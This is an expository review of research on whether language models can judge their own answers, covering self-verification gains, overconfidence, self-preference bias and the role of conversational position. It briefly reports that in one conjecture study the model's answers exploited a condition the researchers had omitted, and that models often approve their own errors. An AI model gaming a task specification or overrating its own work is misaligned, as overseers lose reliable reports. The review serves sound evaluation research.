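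The study also shows that familiarity can mislead models. After training on a new cure for the same disease, the models named the new cure when asked, but confirmed both the new and old cures. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with music charts. They were less likely to reject a song if it had held the stated position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

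Ye and colleagues also compared familiar facts, which appeared in the training data, with later events, using the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers were 80 to 84% accurate for familiar facts but only 53 to 55% accurate for later events. However, 80 to 83% of its answers about familiar facts were right, so accepting all of them would have scored about the same. The 7-billion-parameter model got at least 70% of the familiar questions right, but its verdicts on those answers were only 27 to 34% accurate, so it rejected more than half of its right answers.

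### Judging without producing, and producing without judging

It might seem that a model has to learn to solve a problem before it can learn to recognise solutions. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this isn't necessary for one common kind of judge. This judge scores an answer y to a question x by how much training has changed its probability:

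score = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a right answer. If training doubles the probability of each right answer and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged, every right answer scores about 0.69β and every wrong one about zero. The score now separates them perfectly, but the model still produces a right answer only about twice in a million attempts. In general, by the theorem, such a judge can score every right answer at least δ above every wrong one while the model's chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

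Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, unless P = NP, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows a link in the network. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, it scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs, yet it failed to generate a single valid route even for the networks it had trained on. The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, and this one needed labelled examples, so neither result implies that ordinary training gives a chatbot the same ability.

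Checking an answer can also be harder for a model than producing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering tasks such as dialogue, summarising and common-sense reasoning. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing a suitable response but did worse than people at picking the right response from a list. The models had particular trouble when the options differed only slightly. On one summarising task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

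The models also made mistakes about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching plans for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues suggest that training directly rewards models for reproducing text like their training data, and rewards understanding only when it helps with that.

The word "paradox" is a little strong for these results, which show that the models' strengths differ from people's, but not that either model was better at writing answers than at judging them. The two tests also used different standards, since crowd workers could accept any suitable response that a model wrote, while the selection test had only one right option. An open-ended task may have thousands of acceptable responses, so writing one can be easier than spotting a subtle error in somebody else's.

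### When a second look is worth having

A self-check helps mainly when the model can use something that it didn't use, or used badly, the first time. For puzzles and other problems with explicit rules, the model can check its answer against the rules, but an ordinary program is the better checker when it can apply them perfectly, as it often can. In mathematics, the model can repeat a calculation or test a step. A written check is more reliable than a single-token verdict because it gives the model room to do this.

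When a model checks a factual answer, the only new information it has is the answer, which can help it recall the fact but can also seem right because it is familiar. Self-checks on factual questions are more useful for deciding whether to answer at all than for choosing between answers. For summaries and other open-ended writing, the 2022 results suggest asking for a score as well as a critique, because a model may rate an answer poorly without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

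## Do stronger models check their own work better?

Stronger models catch more errors when every model checks the same set of answers. But when each model checks its own answers, stronger models have gained no more than weaker ones, and sometimes less. Recent models still overestimate their chances of success, although their estimates often help to rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed.

In earlier studies, Kadavath and colleagues inferred that checking improves faster than answering as models grow, and Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with pre-training compute in base models. A model that knows more chemistry should also be better at spotting mistakes in chemistry. But a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer for a check to remove, and those that remain come from the questions it found hardest.

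### Better judges, harder mistakes

On the mathematical solutions in *Hard2Verify*, models that were better at solving hard problems were generally also better at checking. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and GPT-4.1 about 14%. All three accepted at least 88% of the right steps, so the weaker checkers failed mainly by accepting wrong steps.

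*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as solvers with the same 15 as checkers and found that wrong answers from stronger solvers were harder to detect. Weak solvers often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. Stronger solvers made fewer of these errors.

A strong model checking itself is therefore a better judge facing harder errors, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

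### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues made the broadest measurement, testing 21 post-trained models and 16 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered school and competition maths, 3-SAT, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense, and three tests of subject knowledge. Each checker received a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt always described the answer as a student's, so a model checking its own work was not told that the answer was its own.

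Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers with models checking answers from other models in the same family, such as a large Llama model checking a small one, and from other families. They measured the benefit by verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the verifier accepts.

Verifier gain predicted the actual benefit of resampling well across 144 pairings of solver and checker, but those pairings used only the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families. None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the test doesn't cover the largest models in the study.

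Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and more accurate solvers gained no more from it than less accurate ones. The more accurate solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers (a higher false acceptance rate). Gains were largest when models checked answers from other model families, and there the false acceptance rate fell slightly as the checker's solving ability rose.

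Post-training for reasoning widened this difference. It raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for the Qwen3 models. In both families, it also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification, but it made them more useful for checking answers from other model families.

When a strong model checks other model families, most of the answers come from weaker models and are correct less often, which leaves more errors to find. This could produce part of the advantage of checking other families even if models judged their own answers as well as other models' answers.

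The false acceptance rate depends on which errors the checker is given, though not on the base rate in this way. A strong model's own errors come from questions that were too hard for a strong model. Lu and colleagues also found that, across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. They conclude that models favour solutions resembling their own, though models that produce similar solutions may also have similar abilities.

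### A check already spent?

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they have already checked while solving. The team found a phrase such as "let me check", "wait" or "that's wrong" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The two families that checked spontaneously also gained the least from self-verification. This could explain why Song and colleagues, who tested only older base models, found a more encouraging trend.

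This explanation would also account for the high false acceptance rates. Suppose a model would get 20 of 100 answers wrong and can detect 10 of those errors. A separate check would then accept the other 10, a false acceptance rate of 50%. If the model instead finds and fixes the 10 detectable errors while solving, only the 10 it can't detect remain. A separate check would accept all of them, so the false acceptance rate would rise to 100% even though the model is just as good at detecting errors as before.

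But the keyword scan is weak evidence that this happens. It counts a solution as checked if "wait" appears even once, whether or not the model found anything. The comparison also uses four model families that differ in many other ways.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested more directly whether checks during reasoning have any effect. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, used another model to find every candidate answer, and compared the first answer in each solution with the final one. Further reasoning left the candidate answer unchanged more than 90% of the time, and the rate of changes from a wrong answer to a right one was mostly below 2%. The reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

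A low rate of correction doesn't by itself show poor judgement, because a model should confirm a first answer that is right. The rise in accuracy is more informative, and it is about as large as the 1 to 2.5 points that most of the Qwen-1.5 models gained from a separate written check on school maths. The tests differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that reasoning models already get roughly the usual small gain from checking their work.

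Kang and colleagues count only what follows the first answer. A model can also check and correct intermediate results before reaching that answer, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines those checks. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40% to 58% of the steps in which the model reflected on its own work were rechecks of earlier results. About 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

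Long and colleagues conclude that models check too often. Still, the 5 to 15% of rechecks that find an error can add up over a long solution. If one recheck in ten finds an error, a solution with twenty rechecks will contain two corrections on average. The researchers also built a system that interrupts a recheck when similar ones in the past had rarely found errors. It saved up to 20.3% of tokens without reducing accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary, but the system was designed to keep the useful ones.

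Training on solutions full of checks may help mostly by improving a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped after the first candidate answer and on solutions that continued to the sixth. Models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Reasoning models may therefore leave few errors for a separate check to catch mostly because they solve more problems on the first try.

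Strong models can still catch errors in their own work. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own solutions to difficult proof problems. On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so on those problems the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Models make many errors on hard proofs even after reasoning at length, which leaves plenty for them to find when they check.

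Another check is unlikely to help much on easier problems. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and a plain self-check improved none of them on the GSM8K school maths problems.

### Picking one answer out of eight

A model that samples several answers can use its judgement to choose between them. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper, using 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced eight answers to each problem and then picked one. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9%).

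Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible gain. This compares its choice with what a single answer would have achieved:

share recovered = (accuracy of chosen answers − accuracy of a single answer) / (coverage − accuracy of a single answer)

Coverage here is 54.7%. The formula implies that a single answer was right about 34.7% of the time, or on about 30 problems. Perfect selection would have added 17 problems, and the model's own choices added about 6. The model's judgement therefore helped, but it missed most of the possible gain.

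Full coverage is a demanding standard because a problem counts as solved if even one of eight answers is right, including by luck. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows how far coverage and selection can diverge when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, eight samples include the right answer 83% of the time. With more samples, coverage approaches 100%, but so does the chance that a majority vote chooses the wrong answer. Jain found that voting didn't help on the AIME problems either.

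The other model in the study, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its possible gain. Jain writes that the stronger generator had the larger gap between coverage and selection, and concludes that the problem grows with ability. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The absolute gap also depends on the size of the possible gain, so a model can have a larger gap while choosing equally well.

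Some of the other results involve very few problems. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points (three problems) when a stronger model from the other family chose the answers, and fell by 2.3 points (two problems) when a weaker one did. These differences fit the idea that a checker needs to be at least as capable as the solver, but chance could easily have produced them.

GPT-5.4-mini's single-answer accuracy of 35% is also surprisingly low. Kang and colleagues report 30 to 80% on AIME problems for the reasoning models of 2025, so GPT-5.4-mini may have answered with little reasoning. If so, it hadn't already checked its work while answering, and a model that reasons at length might gain less from choosing among its own answers.

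### Forecasting success on open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested self-assessment on problems whose answers nobody knew. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model had to estimate its chance of proving or disproving each conjecture and include only those it put at 50% or higher. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on the conjectures with web search and computing tools, while other copies reviewed the results.

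The researchers left 13 conjectures out of the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three weren't clear true-or-false questions. In the other two, the researchers had left out a condition, and the model's answer took advantage of the gap. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87. The program Lean checked the proofs, although some of them assume geometric results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

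| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts were far off as literal probabilities. They averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 from forecasting 10% every time.

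The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four (23.5%) of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, and five (7.1%) of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the forecasts to decide where to start.

Even this result is uncertain, because there were only nine successes and several were related. For example, one argument settled two conjectures and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also didn't hold the model's effort per conjecture constant. If the model worked harder on the problems it considered promising, that alone could have made its ranking look better.

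The request probably made the calibration worse, because a model that could find only twenty conjectures with a real 50% chance would have had to inflate its estimates to supply a hundred. The list also excluded forecasts below 50%, so the study doesn't show whether the model can recognise a hopeless problem.

The model also made these forecasts before attempting the conjectures, and forecasting is a different task from checking a finished proof. After working on the conjectures, it reported only partial progress on 75 of the 100 and didn't claim to have settled them. This assessment was much more cautious than its forecasts, though by then it could also draw on its failed attempts and feedback from the reviewing copies.

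### Do newer models know their limits better?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared successive Llama, GPT and Claude models. Before attempting each of 1,140 Python tasks, a model estimated its chance of success. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this ranking than earlier ones. Claude models improved, although most still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

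In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, and it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do.

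Barkan and colleagues also had ten models re-estimate their chances of success throughout long software-repair tasks. Only four models' estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step, even though the models could by then see their own work. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

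More recent results are slightly more favorable to the larger models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Some of this difference follows from ability alone. A model that succeeds 80% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 20 points. Even a model that always predicted 90% would appear better calibrated as its success rate rose toward 90%.

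In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent built a statistical model to forecast investment returns, concluded whether returns were predictable, and then estimated the probability that its model would beat a simple benchmark on new data. The table covers only the cases with artificial data in which the agent concluded that returns were predictable.

| Agent | Average stated probability | Beat the benchmark |
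|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The three commercial agents were overconfident by 18 to 31 points, and the older open model by 46. Returns are noisy, so even a good judge would often have been wrong about a single case, but it would have stated lower probabilities to account for the noise. The stated probabilities also added little to the agents' yes-or-no conclusions as predictors of which models would succeed. Including them improved the Brier score by at most 0.005, which was indistinguishable from no improvement.

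## Are models more lenient with their own errors than with others' errors?

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Much of this seems to happen because they repeat the same mistake while checking, and less because they favour their own text. These causes are easy to confuse with each other and with general leniency, because a checker that approves nearly everything will also approve most of its own errors.

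The remedy depends on the cause. If the model is lenient with all answers, a stricter cut-off can offset this. If it tends to repeat its own mistakes when checking, a different model may catch them, which fits the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found when models checked other families. If the leniency comes from how the prompt presents the answer, rewriting the prompt may be enough.

Suppose a model answers that the third US president was James Monroe, then accepts that answer when checking it. The table shows how often the model would accept other answers, compared with its own, if only one cause were at work.

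| Why it accepts "Monroe" | Another model's different error | Another model's "Monroe" | Its own "Monroe", shown as a user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is lenient with everyone | As often | As often | As often |
| It repeats its own mistake | Less often | As often | As often |
| It recognises its own wording | Less often | Less often | As often |
| The answer stands in its own turn | As often, if in the same place | As often, if in the same place | Less often |

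### Six models checking medical images

*Verification Mirage* compares on a large scale how models treat their own and others' errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In a new conversation, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published scores imply that they also rejected about 19% of their right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

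To test whether the models were lenient with all errors or only their own, the researchers had each of the six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had produced, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The prompt did not identify which model had written an answer. The researchers adjusted statistically for how lenient each checker was in general, how easily each model's errors passed any checker, and differences between questions. After these adjustments, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it.

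The odds of accepting an error are the share of errors accepted divided by the share rejected. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of about 78%, and multiplying them by 8.5 gives about 93%.

General leniency therefore can't explain the whole result, although it was common. In one test, the researchers showed the model Phi-4 pairs of conflicting answers to the same question. It accepted both answers in 187 of 255 pairs, including 63 of the 68 pairs in which the answers were "yes" and "no".

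Hiding authorship also rules out any effect of a label, but a model could still have recognised its own wording. The researchers tested whether models generally prefer their own outputs, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models'. The researchers conclude that this general preference can't explain all of the leniency towards errors.

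The 7-point difference only weakly supports that conclusion. Three of the six models showed essentially no difference, and none showed a clear one after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' preference for their own right answers is also ambiguous, because a checker that works out the answer again and approves whatever matches would show the same preference. It would reject other models' right answers to questions it gets wrong.

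A better test is to hide the proposed answer and have the model solve the problem again, so it has no text to recognise. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Under stricter scoring, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. This is strong evidence of repeated mistakes, although a model run at a temperature of zero will nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. The original prompt also asked for concise answers, which have little style for a model to recognise.

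### Why images may be a hard case, and a three-step repair

A model can't check a diagnosis from a medical image as quickly as a Sudoku grid, because it has to find the same feature in the image that it may have missed before. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The researchers treat this as a reason to study medical images, but don't claim that medicine itself causes the difference.

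The models' verdicts also depended rather little on the image. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset, the models still accepted 66% of the answers they had wrongly accepted before and 70% of those they had rightly accepted. The similar image may often have shown the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models weren't using the images. But marking the relevant region on the original image didn't reliably improve their judgment.

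In another test, the models judged whether statements about an object's position in an image were correct, for example that it was left of centre. They judged correctly 48% of the time without help and 57% of the time when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question. Because these models often failed to use a decisive fact, they are poor proxies for the leading systems of late 2026, and the 71% figure is not a reliable estimate for those systems.

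MirageCheck, the researchers' fix, rechecks only answers the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, which produces a rival answer. For example, the accepted answer might be pneumonia and the rival answer a collapsed lung.

- **Contrast:** the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as whether lung markings reach the chest wall.
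- **Measure:** in a new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
- **Bind:** the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports.

The acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. Every step uses the same model, without extra training or access to the true answer.

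Averaged over the six models, the repair lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 71% to 45%, but raised the share of correct answers rejected from 19% to 36%. Balanced accuracy rose from 55% to 60%. The best alternative, in which the model described the relevant evidence before seeing the answer, accepted 59% of wrong answers and had a balanced accuracy of 57%. Solving the problem again and comparing the answers did worse than the ordinary check, accepting about 90% of wrong answers.

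The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's tables give different figures. The false acceptance rate after the repair is 40% in the table of results by dataset but 45% in the other, although both should average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. It is also unclear how the repair withdrew more than a third of the wrong acceptances when fresh answers conflicted with only about a fifth of the errors. The repair may have counted some differences in wording as disagreements, which could help explain why it lost so many right answers.

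The repair needs about nine model calls per answer, but a majority vote of nine ordinary checks was less effective. On the cases where both methods and a third one returned a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and the repair accepted 56%. The researchers also used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check and ended at 41.3% with the repair, so the repair prevented the decline but produced almost no net improvement.

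### The same text in a different speaker's turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, directly tested the effect of presentation by keeping the answer the same and changing where it appeared. Models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, then rated how correct the patches were. SWE-bench's tests determined which patches worked.

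When the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and the user then asked for a rating, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches.

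The model had the same weights and judged the same code each time, so neither a repeated mistake nor familiar wording can explain the drop by itself. Position alone can't explain it either, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model had written the patch in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. The comparison between a model's own patches and another model's seems to be between GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, so the rater changed as well as the authorship. But average ratings across many pairs of models show the same pattern, with the largest effects where a model rates its own work.

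In a new conversation, telling a model that the patch was its own or another model's had little effect, typically moving the average rating of the code's risk by less than half a point out of ten. The test did not ask for ratings of correctness. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it mattered whose turn an answer appeared in, even though the models hadn't chosen most of the answers. Whether actual authorship matters may therefore depend on the task.

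An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what most self-checks achieve, which suggests the failing patches were easy to spot. The drop could be larger or smaller for subtle bugs. Running the check in a new conversation takes little effort, and in this case it removed the problem.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, also moved identical errors between speakers, but measured whether models would correct them without being asked. When the error was in the user's message, the model replied to it in a new turn. When it was in the model's own turn, the model simply continued writing after the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of successful corrections that disappears when the error moves:

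blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

The table shows the average accuracy of 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Test | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with wrong answers | 91% | 50% | 96% |
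| School maths with inserted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths with errors from real model solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could fix many of these errors but didn't do so without the added word. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

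Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the typical example contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though fewer than 2% of the examples were mathematical.

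The role attached to the text also measurably affects the model's activations. Tsui found a direction in the activations that distinguished errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's turn. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this direction, towards the user's side, raised accuracy on the school maths errors from 2% to 26%. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

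The benchmark may not measure leniency, because a model that has written that 1 + 1 is 3 may simply end its turn without judging the answer, while a user's message containing the same mistake invites a reply. The two conditions therefore differ in more than apparent authorship, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role. A prompt that explicitly asks for a check already has some of the effect of "Wait", so the 64.5% figure doesn't predict how often a self-check will approve an error.

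The effect was also much smaller for mistakes the models had actually made. Tsui took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected and moved them to the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. These low rates suggest that the small models mostly lacked the knowledge to fix their own mistakes, though some failures may have had other causes.

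### Preferring familiar text, or preferring better answers

Much of the related research has models compare two answers instead of judging one. Researchers speak of self-preference when a judge favours its own output over another model's. One proposed cause is familiarity, measured by perplexity. For a text of n tokens to which the judge gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

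A text has low perplexity when a model finds it predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared models' judgments with people's and found that nearly all the models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. Models also tend to find their own outputs predictable, so a judge could favour its own text without recognising it. In that case, it would favour equally predictable text from another model just as much.

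The effect of familiarity is hard to separate from the effect of repeating a mistake. If a model gives the wrong answer "Monroe" a high probability, that answer is familiar to the model, and the model is also likely to produce it again when it reworks the question.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. It divides the rate at which judges wrongly favour their own outputs by the rate at which they wrongly favour other models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.03 on health conversations but 1.48 on programming problems. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly all of the bias in health conversations, but not in code. On code, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the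 judge identified as its own. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, although a judge might also be more inclined to claim an output that it already rates highly.

A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting an independent estimate of quality from the judge's scores for its own responses. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where answers could be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own.

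But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong when the other was right. Suppose that in 100 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the model is right in 95 and chooses its own answer in 93 of those. It also chooses its own answer in 4 of the 5 pairs where it is wrong. Then its answer is correct 96% of the time that it chooses it, yet it chooses 80% of its own wrong answers. An average over all the comparisons would hide this almost completely.

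A model that got a problem wrong is probably a poor judge of that problem, so the 86% doesn't prove favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, the average probability Qwen2.5 72B gave to a wrong answer being better than a right one was 62% when the wrong answer was its own and 43% when it was another model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were about 35%, so its apparent self-preference was just poor judgment on hard questions.

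Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Judges varied widely around that average, which includes some that were harsher on themselves. GPT-4, for instance, preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own inferior ones. Several larger models still showed self-preference clearly above the control, as Qwen2.5 72B did on MMLU.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. A judge that was only repeating its mistake should favour both versions equally, so the remaining preference for its own version probably comes from something in its wording or reasoning. The medical study may have found a much stronger effect in small models because other models' errors on open-ended questions were probably often different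 from the checker's own, and a checker repeating its own mistake would tend to reject them.

It is unclear whether written reasoning makes judges fairer to other models. Chen and colleagues found that judges sided with their own errors less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary step-by-step prompts against their control and got inconsistent results. Self-preference rose in some Qwen models.

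## Which false answers does self-checking let through?

Self-checking mostly lets through errors that the model repeats while checking, along with proofs and software that look finished but have a gap. A second look tends to catch chance errors, such as a miscopied digit, because the model usually gets that step right. Repeated errors come from a false belief or faulty method that the model also uses when it checks, which is probably one reason models accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

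### What repeated checks can catch

Suppose a fraction c of wrong answers rest on shared errors, which no check catches, and each check catches any other wrong answer with probability d. A program runs n independent checks and rejects the answer if any of them objects. The share of wrong answers that still pass is:

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ⁿ

If self-checking never catches 30% of a model's wrong answers, and each check independently has a 60% chance of catching any of the others, then 58% of the wrong answers pass one check, 41% pass two and 30.7% pass five. More checks cannot bring the figure below 30%.

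The formula assumes that all slips are equally easy to catch and that the checks succeed or fail independently. Real checks will probably do worse. If each check catches half of the slips with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but 35.9% of wrong answers survive five checks. The formula also leaves out right answers that the checks reject. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, again independently, five checks reject 41% of them.

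In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if every verification run accepts it. With up to eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps in the *Hard2Verify* proofs, but false alarms also rose with each run. Other models wrote those proofs, so the 10% or so it missed doesn't show how many of its own errors GPT-5.4 mini would miss.

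A majority vote among checks helps much less. With the same c and d, a majority vote of five would still pass 52% of wrong answers, because it misses any error that only one or two of the checks catch. *Hard2Verify* reports a similar result for the open model gpt-oss-20B, where a vote among 4 to 16 quick checks did barely better than a single check.

### When every sample agrees

Asking a model the same question many times shows which errors it repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all give that same answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

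They then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from right answers, averaging the AUROCs over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The collapse in the first row follows almost by definition, because a self-consistent error has no disagreement to detect. The P(True) result is more informative because it got worse but stayed above chance, which means a model sometimes assigns low confidence to an answer that it gives every time. Counting self-consistent errors would therefore overestimate c.

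*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether agreement among a model's samples is a useful confidence signal. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition maths. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Across all GPQA cases, its majority answer was wrong about 52% of the time, so keeping only the cases with high agreement lowered the error rate by only about four percentage points.

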